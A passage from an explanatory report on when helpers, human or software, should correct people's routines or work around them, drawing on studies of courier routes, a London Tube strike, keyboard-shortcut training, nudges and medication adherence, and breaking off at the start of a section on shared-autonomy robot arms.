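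Inexperienced couriers (those with 11 days of work or fewer) had routes that took 2.25 times as long as the best ones on average, compared with 1.83 times for experienced couriers. But the medians were almost identical, at 1.55 and 1.54. The difference came mostly from very bad routes. The worst 1% of routes took at least 8.6 times as long as the best route among inexperienced couriers, and at least 4.4 times as long among experienced ones.

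The 54% figure may be too high for three reasons. The researchers had to predict travel times, and a program searching for the quickest route tends to pick routes whose times were underestimated. They also didn't know which navigation tools the couriers used, so the couriers may never have seen anything like the calculated route. And they had no data on customers, so they couldn't tell whether a courier had taken a longer route to catch someone at home.

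| | Amazon contest | Shanghai study |
|---|---|---|
| Routes compared with the quickest | 1,107, all graded high | 54,390, ungraded |
| Extra time on the drivers' routes | 12.9% on average | 54% at the median, 91% on average |
| Standard of a good route | What experienced drivers did | Shortest predicted time |

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's test set was a selection of its best routes, driven by people who had started from a computed plan, while the Shanghai data included couriers in their first week. An experienced driver may well spend 23 extra minutes to get easier parking, but a newcomer who takes eight times as long as necessary is almost certainly making mistakes. Each project also assumed part of its answer. Amazon assumed that good drivers want the right things and plan well, and the Shanghai study assumed that couriers want to save time and plan badly.

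### Tests a helper can apply

Experience is a useful clue, because people tend to grow out of simple mistakes. The worst Shanghai routes were less common among experienced couriers, which suggests that many of them were errors, although the worst couriers may have quit instead of improving. The typical route was no better, so its extra length must come from something that experience doesn't remove, such as a preference, a lasting bias or a flaw in the predictions. Experts can also depart from instructions more often and still do better work. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe a study in which reading scans out of the assigned order generally slowed radiologists down, but the more experienced ones deviated more and were also more productive.

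Outcomes can help show whether a person is making a mistake, if the helper measures enough of them. A courier's route may be better than the planned one if it takes longer but results in fewer failed deliveries. The helper has to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the person had followed the advice, as the box example showed. The most reliable way to find out is to vary the advice at random, as at Alibaba. In another study that Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul recount, people who stocked vending machines often ignored a program's recommendations and did no worse.

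A repeated pattern rules out a random slip, but it could still be a bias or a preference. The circumstances in which the pattern appears are more informative. Shanghai couriers were less willing to travel to a distant stop to improve the whole route when they had many packages left, which suggests that they found long routes hard to plan. A courier who avoids a street only on school mornings probably knows about the traffic there.

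A helper can combine these clues with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each explanation's starting probability by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a courier always leaves a nearby street until the end of the morning. The helper first thinks this is probably a mistake. It then learns that most experienced couriers in the area do the same, and that this courier stops doing it during the school holidays. The figures are invented for illustration.

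| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance that experienced couriers do the same | Updated probability | Chance that the habit stops in the holidays | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 50% | 20% | 26% | 10% | 6% |
| Preference | 20% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 3% |
| Hidden knowledge | 30% | 80% | 63% | 60% | 91% |

If both clues had pointed the other way, the same figures would have given 68% for a mistake, 27% for a preference and 5% for hidden knowledge. So these two tests are good at detecting hidden knowledge, but they don't help tell a mistake from a preference. Each clue is equally likely under both, so in both cases a mistake remains two and a half times as likely as a preference, as it was at the start. The chances in the table are also assumptions, and a helper that has them wrong will be confident about the wrong explanation.

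The helper usually has to talk to the person to tell a mistake from a preference. It could tell the courier that going to the street first would save 10 minutes and ask whether there is a reason to leave it until last. "I hadn't noticed" suggests a mistake, while "I like to finish somewhere quiet" suggests a preference. If the reason is a fact about the street, such as having nowhere to park before ten, the helper can check it against other couriers' stops. Some people will agree that the other order is faster and carry on as before, which is harder to interpret. The architect with the air vents also knew the faster command, but he may not have enjoyed cutting the lines by hand.

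## Whether people change when shown a better way

The architect with the air vents already knew the faster command, so telling him might have changed nothing. Anyone who favours correction has to account for people like him, because advice that nobody follows still takes time and attention, and stronger measures are hard to justify if people return to their old method as soon as the pressure stops. Experiments can measure how often people actually switch, and one of the largest was unplanned.

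### Commuters during a Tube strike

In February 2014, London Underground staff went on strike for two days, and 171 of the network's 270 stations closed for at least part of that time. Many commuters had to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records to measure how many of them kept their new route after the stations reopened.

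The records covered four weeks and showed where and when each cardholder entered and left the network. The researchers selected about 18,000 people who travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day and on at least one day of the strike. Before the strike, these people made their usual journey on about 84% of mornings.

Some commuters would have changed their journey that month anyway, so the researchers compared those who had changed during the strike with those who hadn't. After the strike, commuters who had kept to their usual journey made it 1.1 percentage points less often, while those who had taken a different journey made their usual one 6.8 points less often. The difference of 5.7 points is the estimated effect of having to change.

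The researchers then looked at 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike, and checked how they were travelling a week after normal service resumed. The share who switched because of the strike depends on who counts as disrupted.

| Who counts as disrupted | Extra share who had switched a week later |
|---|---|
| People who took a different journey during the strike | 5.4 percentage points |
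| People whose usual entry or exit station closed | 2.6 points |
| People whose journeys took much more or less time than usual | 1.2 to 2.8 points |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the first figure, partly because the second misses people who normally changed trains at a closed station. But people partly chose whether to be in the first group, and someone who readily tries another route during a strike may also do so in an ordinary week. Commuters had no say in which stations closed, so the second figure is safer, though probably too low. The University of Cambridge's summary of the study gives the share as about one in 20, near the top of the range. However, the records don't show whether someone changed lines between the same two stations, so the study may have missed some people who switched.

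Disrupted commuters' journeys became about 1% shorter relative to everyone else's, or roughly 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey. This average includes people who went back to their old route, so those who found a better one probably saved much more. Some may also have gained a quieter train or a nicer walk, which the records don't include.

The Underground map seems to have been part of the problem, because it shows the order of the stations but distorts the distances between them. Many people pay to ride between Covent Garden and Leicester Square, which are only 260 metres apart. The researchers measured how badly the map misrepresents distances within 2 kilometres of each station. Disrupted commuters generally changed their journeys more where the distortion was greater, although this didn't hold for every definition of disruption. The map also doesn't show how fast the trains run, and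 there were signs that people on slow lines switched more.

People might have had a good reason not to look for better routes, since trying one can make them late. But Larcom and colleagues calculate that this would justify not looking only if trying the most promising new route for a day cost a commuter more than £380. They assume a saving of 40 seconds a day for four years, or about 11 hours in total, so they are valuing an hour at roughly £34. That is generous, but even at a third of that value, a trial would have to cost over £120, which still seems far too high. In the published version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) conclude a little more cautiously that the cost of searching alone probably doesn't explain the behaviour. People do seem to explore too little, at least on a journey they make every working day.

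The study doesn't show that most commuters had a better route. Even on the highest estimate, the strike led only about 5% of disrupted commuters to switch, and many of the others may have been on their best route already. The study also doesn't show that commuters would have agreed to the disruption. The strike added about 4.5 minutes to each journey, or 18 minutes over two days. Saving 40 seconds a day, the average disrupted commuter would recover that time in 27 working days, but this average combines a few people who gained a lot with many who only lost time. The 27-day estimate also assumes that the gains last, and the researchers could observe only six working days after the strike.

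Tim Willems, one of the researchers, suggested that perhaps we shouldn't be too frustrated "that others sometimes take decisions for us". A net gain across the network doesn't quite support this, because the people who lost time never agreed to lose it for the others' benefit. A journey-planning app could encourage experimentation more gently by asking a commuter to try one promising route on a day when being late doesn't matter, and the commuter could refuse. Larcom and colleagues think such prompts are worth investigating. Online journey planners already existed in 2014, though, so having the information available to look up evidently wasn't enough.

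### Moving people from menus to keyboard shortcuts

Software designers can interrupt a habit on purpose. Grossman, Dragicevic and Balakrishnan tried this with keyboard shortcuts, such as Ctrl+S for saving a file, in *Strategies for Accelerating On-line Learning of Hotkeys* (2007). Ordinary menus show the shortcut next to each command, but by the time people see it, they have nearly finished choosing the command with the mouse, so they have little reason to learn it.

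In these experiments, people saw a picture of a familiar object, such as a cat, and either picked its name from a menu or pressed its shortcut. A pilot study with five people compared an ordinary menu with four new designs:

- After each menu selection, the shortcut blinked and followed the cursor.
- A synthesised voice read the shortcut aloud.
- People had to wait two seconds after each menu selection, with the shortcut on display.
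- The menu showed the shortcuts but its commands didn't work, so people had to press the keys.

The blinking shortcut did no better than the ordinary menu, probably because people were already looking at their next task. The delay gave no significant gain either, and people liked it least, rating its helpfulness at 2.2 out of 7. The spoken version scored 6.6 and the disabled menu scored 4.

The main experiment compared the spoken version and the disabled menu with the ordinary menu, using 42 other people. Both more than doubled the use of shortcuts, mostly by getting people to start. Half of the 14 people with the ordinary menu never used a shortcut without opening the menu first, compared with one person in the spoken group and nobody in the disabled group. Among people who did use shortcuts, the three groups differed much less, using them for 68% to 72% of selections.

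Both designs slowed people down in the first of the twelve rounds, but by the second round people using them had caught up with those using the ordinary menu, and after that they were faster. A longer slowdown of this kind sends typists back to looking at the keys, but here the design helped people get through it. They didn't rate either design as more distracting than the ordinary menu. But Grossman and colleagues paid people according to their speed, and somebody who only wants to finish a letter would probably be less patient with a menu that doesn't work.

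*Promoting Hotkey Use through Rehearsal with ExposeHK* (Malacria, Bailly and colleagues, 2013) describes ExposeHK, which displays every shortcut on top of its toolbar button or menu item while the user holds down the Control key. People who didn't know a shortcut could find it and press it without touching the mouse, so they practised the same movement they would make as experts. With ExposeHK on toolbars, people used shortcuts for 94% of selections, compared with 50% when a voice read the shortcuts aloud. The 94% includes shortcuts that people had just looked up, so it doesn't show that they had memorised more. The result still suggests that designers can get people to use shortcuts without taking the menu away or making the mouse harder to use.

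People still had to know ExposeHK was there, and everyone in the study saw a short demonstration first. Some people in the pilot studies kept using the mouse despite written on-screen instructions, and changed only when somebody told them to.

Another approach is to show people how much time they are losing. Malacria, Scarr and colleagues (2013), in *Skillometers*, gave half of 24 participants a small display that charted their last six commands and estimated how much time shortcuts would have saved. It also graded them from "Slowpoke" to "Superstar". By the tenth repetition of the same eight commands, the group with the display used shortcuts for 80% of them, compared with 42% in the other group. Yet they weren't significantly faster overall. Each shortcut took less time than the toolbar or menu, but people with the display became slower with the toolbar, perhaps because they were trying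 to memorise shortcuts. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so it may have ended before learning the shortcuts could make them faster overall.

| Design | Shortcut use | Shortcut use with an ordinary design | Time per command | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-second delay (pilot) | 59% | 57% | No significant gain | Disliked |
| Spoken shortcut | 67% | 29% | 11% shorter | No more distracting than an ordinary menu |
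| Disabled menu | 73% | 29% | 13% shorter | No more distracting than an ordinary menu |
| ExposeHK on a toolbar | 94%, including shortcuts looked up | 35% | No significant difference | Two thirds ranked it first of three designs |
| Display of time lost | 50% | 28% | No significant difference | Some ignored parts of it |

None of these experiments tested what people remembered on a later day, so they provide little evidence about retention. Kostuk and Gutwin (2026), in *Spaced Repetition for UI Expertise Development*, offer a hint about how to improve it. They taught ten shortcuts to 13 people in three groups. One group spread its practice over several days and needed 48 attempts on average. Another practiced in one sitting with a program that adapted to mistakes, and needed 72. The third did a fixed 100. Error rates on the final test didn't differ significantly between the groups, but each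 group had only four or five people, and everyone took the test on the last day of practice.

### One tip from an algorithm

A helper that has found twenty things wrong with somebody's method has to decide which to mention. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, built an algorithm that picks one. They tested it on an online game in which the player runs a kitchen and assigns the chopping, cooking and plating of four burgers to a chef, a sous-chef and a server. The workers are good at different things, and the aim is to finish in as few steps as possible. It is easy to miss that leaving a worker idle until a more suitable task comes up is sometimes best.

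The algorithm starts from records of people playing without any tips. It considers simple rules of the form "in this situation, do that", and scores each one roughly as follows:

value of a tip = average over games of the sum of [Q(s, tip's action) − Q(s, player's action)]

Here Q(s, a) is the result a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and then playing perfectly. If a player's move meant they could finish in 38 steps at best, and the tip's move would have allowed 36, the tip scores 2 points for that move. A tip about a common but harmless mistake scores close to zero, so the algorithm looks for the mistakes that most worsen players' results. It assumes that following the tip wouldn't greatly change which situations people run into.

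In the harder version of the game, the chef left after two rounds and players had to manage four more rounds without one. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned 1,011 people to get no tip or one of three tips.

| Source of the tip | Tip | Share playing perfectly in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | "Server should cook twice" | 19% |
| The most popular choice of earlier players | "Server should cook once" | Under 1% |
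| A simpler algorithm that copied common moves in perfect play | "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Under 1% |
| No tip | None | Under 1% |

People with the algorithm's tip finished the last round in 37.1 steps on average, when the best possible was 34. Those without a tip took four rounds to reach the level this group reached in its first. The simpler algorithm's tip made people play worse than with no tip, so a helper's advice can do harm even when it accurately describes what an expert does. The benefit was smaller in the easier version, in which the chef stayed and where 35% of people with the algorithm's tip played perfectly in the last round, compared with 24% of those without one.

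Bastani and colleagues found that players followed a tip from earlier players more often than one from an algorithm, even though the earlier players were wrong. The algorithm's tip was to have the server cook twice, which looked like a mistake because players had just spent two rounds learning that the server is a slow cook. Nobody knew where their tip came from, so distrust of algorithms doesn't explain the difference. Adherence rose over the rounds as players gained experience, and they also improved in ways the tip hadn't mentioned, which suggests they had come to understand the reason for it.

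This is encouraging for a helper that gives good advice and can wait. But the players had used their old strategy for only a few minutes, and they earned more for finishing quickly. The tip also stayed on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done after it disappeared.

### How much nudges change behaviour

Many helpers would use nudges instead of explicit advice, and researchers disagree about how well nudges work. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option anyway, an effect of this size would raise the share to roughly two thirds.

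Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias in their data. Later the same year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with statistical models that correct for it, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. The average effect fell to 0.04, which would raise a share of 50% to only about 52%. They also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average nudge does very little.

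The best way around selective publication is to count every trial, published or not. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos did this in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) for two large American organisations that test nudges for governments. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges increased the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In a comparison sample of trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

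An effect of 1.4 percentage points is real but small. If an assistant sent a prompt of average effectiveness to 1,000 people, about 14 would change their behaviour because of it, and the rest would ignore it or would have changed anyway. That can be worthwhile for a single letter about a benefit worth hundreds of pounds, but hardly for a daily pop-up about column widths. However, these trials mostly tested letters and messages. Changing a default often has a larger effect because people don't have to do anything.

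Even the effect of a default can shrink over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine American workplace pension plans that enrolled people automatically. Many employees later left their jobs and withdrew the money, and many declined the automatic increases that some plans included. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income, and the automatic increases added another 0.3%. Both effects would have looked much larger in a study that covered only the first few months.

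### When a new method lasts

People seem more likely to stick with a new method when they have tried it and can tell that it is better. One commuter in the London study had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf. During the strike, this person started from Elverson Road instead, then alternated between the two routes before settling on the new one. A helper can make this kind of comparison easier by suggesting a short trial and reporting how long each method took, including the time spent learning.

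The new method also has to be easy at the moment when the person would otherwise use the old one. ExposeHK did well here because it appeared before people reached for the mouse, while the blinking shortcut appeared only after they had finished with it. This requirement also fits Fu and Gray's account of why slow methods persist. If an assistant explains the two-command method at the end of the day, the person has to remember it the next morning, with the familiar menu in front of them.

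Frequent use also helps people change. In Grossman and colleagues' main experiment, people used shortcuts more for the commands that came up most often. Someone who sets column widths twice a week may forget the new method between uses, so the assistant would have to keep reminding them, and the reminders could easily take more attention than the method saves.

An assistant can apply Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's removal test by stopping its prompts for a few weeks. If the person keeps using the new method, the assistant can stay quiet. If they go back to the old one, it could ask why, because they may have found a drawback the assistant hadn't measured. This test doesn't suit every kind of help, since a person may be happy to rely on medicine reminders indefinitely. But if someone has tried a faster spreadsheet method, understood it and returned to the old one, they are unlikely to learn anything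 new from another prompt.

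## What medicine has learned about patients' own routines

Many patients take their medicines in their own way, so doctors have long had to choose between changing a habit and working around it. Mackridge, Wood and Hughes (2025), in *Improving medication adherence in the community*, estimate that patients with long-term conditions fail to take a third to a half of their medicines as intended. Some skip doses, take them at irregular times, or stop altogether. Researchers have tested both changing these habits and working around them, sometimes on tens of thousands of people and often for a year or more, whereas some of the evidence on software habits comes from 15-minute sessions.

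### Forgetting a tablet and deciding against it

Doctors distinguish between two kinds of non-adherence. It is unintentional if the patient forgets the medicine or can't manage it, and intentional if the patient decides to skip it, change the dose or stop.

For *Reasons for non-adherence to cardiometabolic medications*, Kassavou and Sutton (2017) interviewed 19 patients in England with high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes. One woman forgot her tablets when she got up in a rush. She would plan to take them later, but had forgotten again by lunchtime. A man went to stay with his daughter and left half his pills at home. Others chose not to take their medicine. One woman gave up a medicine because she felt she "was walking through treacle", another skipped her tablets at restaurants so nobody would see her take them, and a man skipped his before parties because he didn't want them to mix with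 alcohol.

An alarm might have helped the woman in a rush, but it would only have annoyed the three who had made a decision. The woman with the side effect knew something her doctor needed to hear, and a different medicine might have suited her. The woman at the restaurant wanted privacy, so she might have been happy to take her tablets before going out. The man at the party may have been wrong about the alcohol, and a pharmacist could have told him. Intentional non-adherence, like a courier's odd route, can come from knowledge that others lack, a preference or a mistake.

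*Tailored interventions to improve adherence to medication in elderly patients* (Mendorf, Teschner and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned trial that matches help for people with Parkinson's disease to their main reason for not taking medicine as prescribed. Patients who change their own doses discuss the obstacles with staff, and their doctor may adjust the treatment. Those who don't know what a medicine is for get an explanation. Those who forget their medicine learn to link taking it to a daily habit, with a partner's help if possible. A questionnaire identifies the main reason, which is much easier than inferring it from behaviour, but Mendorf and colleagues point out that doctors often don't ask.

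The two kinds can also overlap. A nurse told Kassavou and Sutton about a patient who took his medicine when he remembered, perhaps two or three times a week. He was forgetting it, but he might have remembered more often if he had thought it mattered.

### Trials of reminders

Choudhry, Krumme and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Reminder Devices on Medication Adherence*, tested cheap reminders on 53,480 Americans who took one to three long-term medicines. According to pharmacy records, they had collected only enough medicine to cover 30% to 80% of the previous year. The researchers sent nothing to one group and mailed everyone else one of three devices: a pillbox with a compartment for each day, a bottle cap showing the time since the last dose, or a strip of toggles to slide after each dose.

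Over the next 12 months, the researchers counted how many people collected enough of every medicine to cover at least 80% of days. In the main analysis, which left out people taking only antidepressants, 15.5% of those with the pillbox did so, compared with 15.1% with the cap, 16.3% with the toggles and 15.1% with no device. The toggles look better only because the researchers couldn't send them to anyone who took a medicine more than once a day. After adjusting for this, they found that none of the devices made a significant difference.

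Nobody had asked for a device, and pharmacy records can't show who used one. The participants had also started with enough tablets for only about two fifths of the year on average, which seems a large shortfall to blame on forgetting.

Ho, Glorioso and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, sent reminders only to people who were late to collect their medicine. Their trial covered 9,501 patients in Colorado who were at least seven days overdue to collect a medicine for a heart condition or a related problem such as high blood pressure. Some got a plain text message, some a message worded as a nudge, and some the nudge plus a chatbot that asked about common obstacles. Each time they were late again, they got up to five more messages over ten days.

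| Group | Days with medicine available, first 3 months | Days with medicine available, full year | Typical length of the first gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 61.4% | 62.0% | 9 days |
| Nudge | 61.1% | 62.3% | 9 days |
| Nudge and chatbot | 61.6% | 63.0% | 10 days |
| No messages | 56.2% | 60.6% | 15 days |

The messages brought people back to the pharmacy about five days sooner the first time. Over the full year, the advantage shrank to about 2 percentage points, mainly because the patients without messages caught up. That difference narrowly missed the threshold for significance that the researchers had set for comparing several kinds of message. The messages didn't reduce emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. The nudges and the chatbot did no better than a plain reminder, which fits the small average effects of nudges in other large trials.

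More elaborate help doesn't necessarily work either. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* describes an Australian trial in which personalised texts had no effect on adherence among 1,424 heart patients after 12 months. *Opportunities for improving use of evidence‐based therapy* describes a trial in which researchers offered heart-attack patients an electronic pill bottle, lottery prizes, counselling and social support. Among 1,509 patients, this package did not significantly improve adherence or health.

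A more recent trial had better results, at least in the short term. Kaiser Permanente's *Digital reminders increase statin prescription refills* (2026) reports that automated messages led more people to collect their cholesterol-lowering statins. But in an editorial quoted by epocrates, a medical reference service, the cardiologist Luke Laffin says it is still uncertain whether such light outreach can "produce durable improvements" among the many high-risk patients who still don't take their medicines.

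Reminders did help in a small trial in Switzerland. Dietrich, Polymeris and colleagues (2023), in *Intake reminders are effective in enhancing adherence to direct oral anticoagulants*, studied stroke patients who took anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, to avoid another stroke. Patients pressed a button on an electronic card at each dose. After three to six months of observation, they spent three months with an alarm and three without, in random order. The alarm flashed and sounded at times the patient had chosen.

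The researchers analysed 84 patients, with an average age of 76. They mainly wanted to know whether a patient took every dose within a few hours of their usual time. With the alarm, 12 of the 84 did so, and without it only 2 did. The typical patient took 96% of doses on time with the alarm and 92% without it. About half of the patients found the alarm impractical, and 18 didn't use it.

These patients had recently had a stroke, had agreed to take part and already took more than 90% of their doses, so they probably missed most of the others because they forgot. The alarm also went off when the dose was due, whereas a pillbox in a drawer is easy to ignore.

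Mackridge and colleagues give a more favourable picture of reminders overall than the large trials do. They combined 15 reviews of ways to improve adherence, one of which found that electronic reminders improved adherence by 0.29 standard deviations. But they left out reviews that found no benefit, and all 15 reviews were of critically low quality by a strict checklist. The large trials are therefore better evidence on reminders alone.

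In their review, programmes with some computer-delivered help improved adherence by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 for those without it. That should worry anyone building a software helper. But the 0.07 figure comes from studies done before 2015, when a computer could do little more than display information or follow a script, so a modern AI assistant might do better.

### Fitting the treatment to the patient

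Doctors can also make treatment easier to follow, for example by prescribing fewer daily doses. In 2001, Claxton, Cramer and Pierce reviewed 76 studies that used electronic monitors to record when patients took their medicines. On average, patients took 79% of their doses when they had one a day, 69% with two, 65% with three and 51% with four. These figures come from different studies of different medicines, and the difference between one and two doses could be due to chance. Still, four doses a day seem to be too many for a lot of people.

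Another option is to put several medicines in one pill. Mackridge and colleagues report that combination pills improved adherence in six of seven randomised trials. The SECURE trial, which José Castellano, Valentín Fuster and colleagues published in 2022, also measured patients' health. It followed 2,499 older people who had had a heart attack in the previous six months. Half got a single pill containing aspirin, a statin and a blood-pressure drug, and the others got their usual treatment.

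Over about three years, 9.5% of the combination-pill group died of cardiovascular disease, had another heart attack or a stroke, or needed urgent treatment to reopen an artery. With usual treatment, 12.7% did, so about one person avoided such an event for every 31 who took the combination pill. At two years, 74% of the combination-pill group reported high adherence, compared with 63% of the usual-treatment group. However, deaths from any cause were almost the same, at 9.3% and 9.5%, and everybody knew which treatment they were getting.

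This is better evidence than any reminder trial provides, because patients took more of their medicine and also had fewer serious events. It also supports the ability-based design principle of changing the system instead of the user. Patients still had to take a pill every day, but they had fewer to manage. The drawbacks are that a doctor can't easily adjust one ingredient, and a patient who forgets the pill misses all three drugs.

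Doctors can also link taking a medicine to something the patient already does. One of Kassavou and Sutton's patients heated milk for his coffee every morning, so he put his pills in the microwave before going to bed and told himself he couldn't have the coffee until he had taken them. Another kept his tablets on the tray where he left his keys and phone. A nurse advised a patient to put hers next to her toothbrush.

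Mackridge and colleagues cite a review in which programmes that linked medicines to daily routines improved adherence by 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for programmes that didn't. The gap is large, but the review compared separate trials, which may have differed in other ways. Linking medicines to routines also combines accommodation with correction, because the patient keeps the same morning routine and adds a tablet to it.

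Such routines can easily break. Liddelow, Mullan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 29 medicine users in Australia, mostly young students, for *A Qualitative Application of Temporal Self-Regulation Theory to Understand Adherence*. One had taken two medicines together every morning. After one of the medicines was switched to the evening, this person was more likely to forget it. A doctor who changes the time of a tablet may therefore be removing the patient's reminder to take it.

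### When an alarm gets in the way of a habit

A habit forms when someone repeats an action after the same cue until the cue prompts it with little thought. An alarm can interfere with this because a patient who waits for the sound doesn't need to link taking a tablet to a cue such as drinking coffee.

In *Beyond Self-Tracking and Reminders* (2015), Katarzyna Stawarz, Anna Cox and Ann Blandford reviewed 115 apps for building habits and found that most relied on reminders and progress charts, with no support for cues from daily life. They then had 133 people take up a simple new task for four weeks. People who got reminders did the task more often, but it became less automatic for them. Linking the task to an event in their existing routine made it more automatic.

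The finding is plausible, but the task wasn't taking medicine, and four weeks is short. An interview in *Barriers and facilitators to medication-assisted treatment for cocaine use disorder* shows how it might apply to medicine. A man who wasn't used to taking anything daily got a text each day about the previous day's pill, and he began taking his next pill when the text arrived. This worked well, but the text had become his cue, so he would have needed a new one when the study ended.

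In the Swiss trial, half of the patients had the alarm first and then went three months without it. Dietrich and colleagues found no sign that its benefit carried over into those months, though with only 84 patients they could have missed a modest lasting effect. By Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's removal test, the alarm seems to have worked like a nudge, without giving patients a new ability.

That may not matter to a patient who can keep the alarm for good. If the help is temporary, however, a good assistant would first ask what the patient already does at that time of day, and suggest keeping the tablets where they do it. It could sound an alarm only if the box was still closed an hour later. Mackridge and colleagues mention text messages that work in a similar way. This should give a habit more chance to form, although some patients might simply learn to wait for the late alarm.

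### Testing whether the habit matters

The man who kept his pills in the microwave took them in the morning, as most people with high blood pressure do. Blood pressure normally falls during sleep, and people whose pressure stays high at night are at greater risk. For some years this seemed a good reason to switch to evening tablets, which some doctors thought might lower pressure at night.

A Spanish research group reported very large benefits from taking the tablets at bedtime. In its second trial, with 19,084 people, patients who did so had 45% fewer heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events than those who took them in the morning. BBC News reported in October 2019 that the pills "work better at bedtime". Other researchers thought the benefit was too large to believe, and some questioned whether the trial had been properly randomised.

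*Cardiovascular outcomes in adults with hypertension with evening versus morning dosing* (Mackenzie, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports the TIME trial, which tested the idea by randomly assigning 21,104 people in Britain to take their usual tablets in the morning or the evening. Two Canadian trials followed. *Antihypertensive Medication Timing and Cardiovascular Events and Death* (2025) reports BedMed, which took place in ordinary family practices. *Bedtime vs Morning Antihypertensive Medications in Frail Older Adults* (Garrison, Youngson and colleagues, 2025) reports BedMed-Frail, which covered nursing-home residents with a typical age of 88.

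| Trial | People | Typical follow-up | Events a year per 100 people, evening or bedtime | Events a year per 100 people, morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | 21,104 | 5.2 years | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| BedMed | 3,357 | 4.6 years | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| BedMed-Frail | 776 | 1.1 years | 29.4 | 31.5 (mostly morning) |

The trials counted slightly different events, so only the two rates within each row are comparable. None of the differences was statistically significant. TIME ruled out a reduction in events of more than 17% from evening tablets, but not a small benefit.

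If doctors had acted on the Spanish results, they would have disrupted millions of morning routines for little or no gain. TIME also suggests how patients would have reacted. At some point, 39.0% of the evening group stopped taking their tablets at the assigned time, compared with 22.5% of the morning group, though they may still have taken them at another time. At least 85% of the patients who described their earlier routine had always taken their tablets in the morning, so many in the evening group were probably returning to their old routine.

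This makes it hard to say whether mornings are better for adherence in general. The *2024 Thai guidelines on the treatment of hypertension* let patients choose but generally recommend mornings, on the grounds that adherence is better then. They cite the figures from TIME, which could equally mean that people adhere best at whatever time they are used to. Mackenzie and colleagues mention earlier research that found worse adherence in the evening, so the recommendation may still be right.

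The time that suits a patient may also depend on who helps them. The American College of Cardiology's *Timing of Antihypertensives Does Not Affect CV Risk, Survival in Primary Care* (2025) quotes an editorial by Sandra Taler, who notes that relatives with other responsibilities may be free to help only later in the day. Taler concludes that "timing of medications doesn't matter as much as consistency in taking them".

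A helper that finds an unusual habit could begin by asking whether the alternative would improve anything the person cares about. If it wouldn't, the helper can go along with the habit without working out whether it is a mistake, a preference or hidden knowledge. The TIME trial took nearly ten years to test this for blood-pressure tablets, but a software company could test it in weeks for many office tasks by suggesting a new method to a random half of its users and comparing how long the two groups take.

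The habit may still matter for some patients, even if it doesn't on average. TIME excluded regular night-shift workers and didn't specifically study people whose blood pressure stays high at night. *Circadian mechanisms in heart failure* treats it as plausible but unproven that such people would benefit from a different dosing time. Working around the habit is a good default for the typical patient, but a doctor who has measured high blood pressure at night may have reason to suggest a change.

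### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A missed anticoagulant can lead to a fatal stroke, while a slow spreadsheet method costs a few seconds. Dietrich and colleagues give half-lives of 8 to 17 hours for the anticoagulants in their trial, which means that the amount in the body halves in that time. The share of a dose that remains is

share left = (1/2)^(t/h)

where t is the time since the dose and h is the half-life. With a half-life of 12 hours, a patient who takes the drug once a day has 25% of the last dose left when the next is due. If they miss that one, only about 6% is left a day later. On a twice-daily schedule, the share falls from 50% to 25% after one missed dose. Switching to fewer doses may therefore help people remember, but it makes each lapse more serious. An insistent alarm that would be unbearable in a spreadsheet can be reasonable here.

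Doctors also have duties that an assistant generally doesn't. They have to explain the risks of a treatment and answer for what they prescribe, so they can't silently go along with a dangerous routine. They can also change the prescription, which an assistant usually can't. An assistant that sees an unopened pillbox may not know that the patient stopped taking the pills because of a side effect, so it would do better to ask what happened and suggest calling the pharmacist than to repeat the reminder.

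Finally, taking medicine more reliably doesn't necessarily make people healthier. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American heart trial, about 15% of the men who reliably took a placebo died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who took it less reliably. A placebo contains no active drug, so the difference must have come from something else about the men, such as how ill they were or how well they looked after themselves. Studies that only compare people who follow advice with people who don't can therefore greatly exaggerate what the advice achieves.

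A drug that works can still do harm. In the Swiss trial, patients who had a stroke or heart attack had typically taken 76% of their anticoagulant doses, while those who had a serious bleed had taken 98%. Only 16 patients had any such event, so the figures are very uncertain, but anticoagulants do make bleeding more likely. A helper that counts only doses taken would rate the patients who bled as its most successful cases.

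## Assistive robots that choose between insisting and complying

An assistive robot arm can do something other than what its user asked for, whereas a pill alarm can only remind. Engineers build these arms for people who have little use of their own, and often mount them on a wheelchair. The user typically steers with a joystick, which is hard work because the gripper can move and turn in six ways and a joystick controls only two or three at a time.

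Shared autonomy makes the job easier by combining the user's commands with the robot's own planning. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, describe a common version. The robot works out which object the user is probably reaching for, plans its own way there, and blends the two commands:

movement = s × robot's command + (1 − s) × user's command

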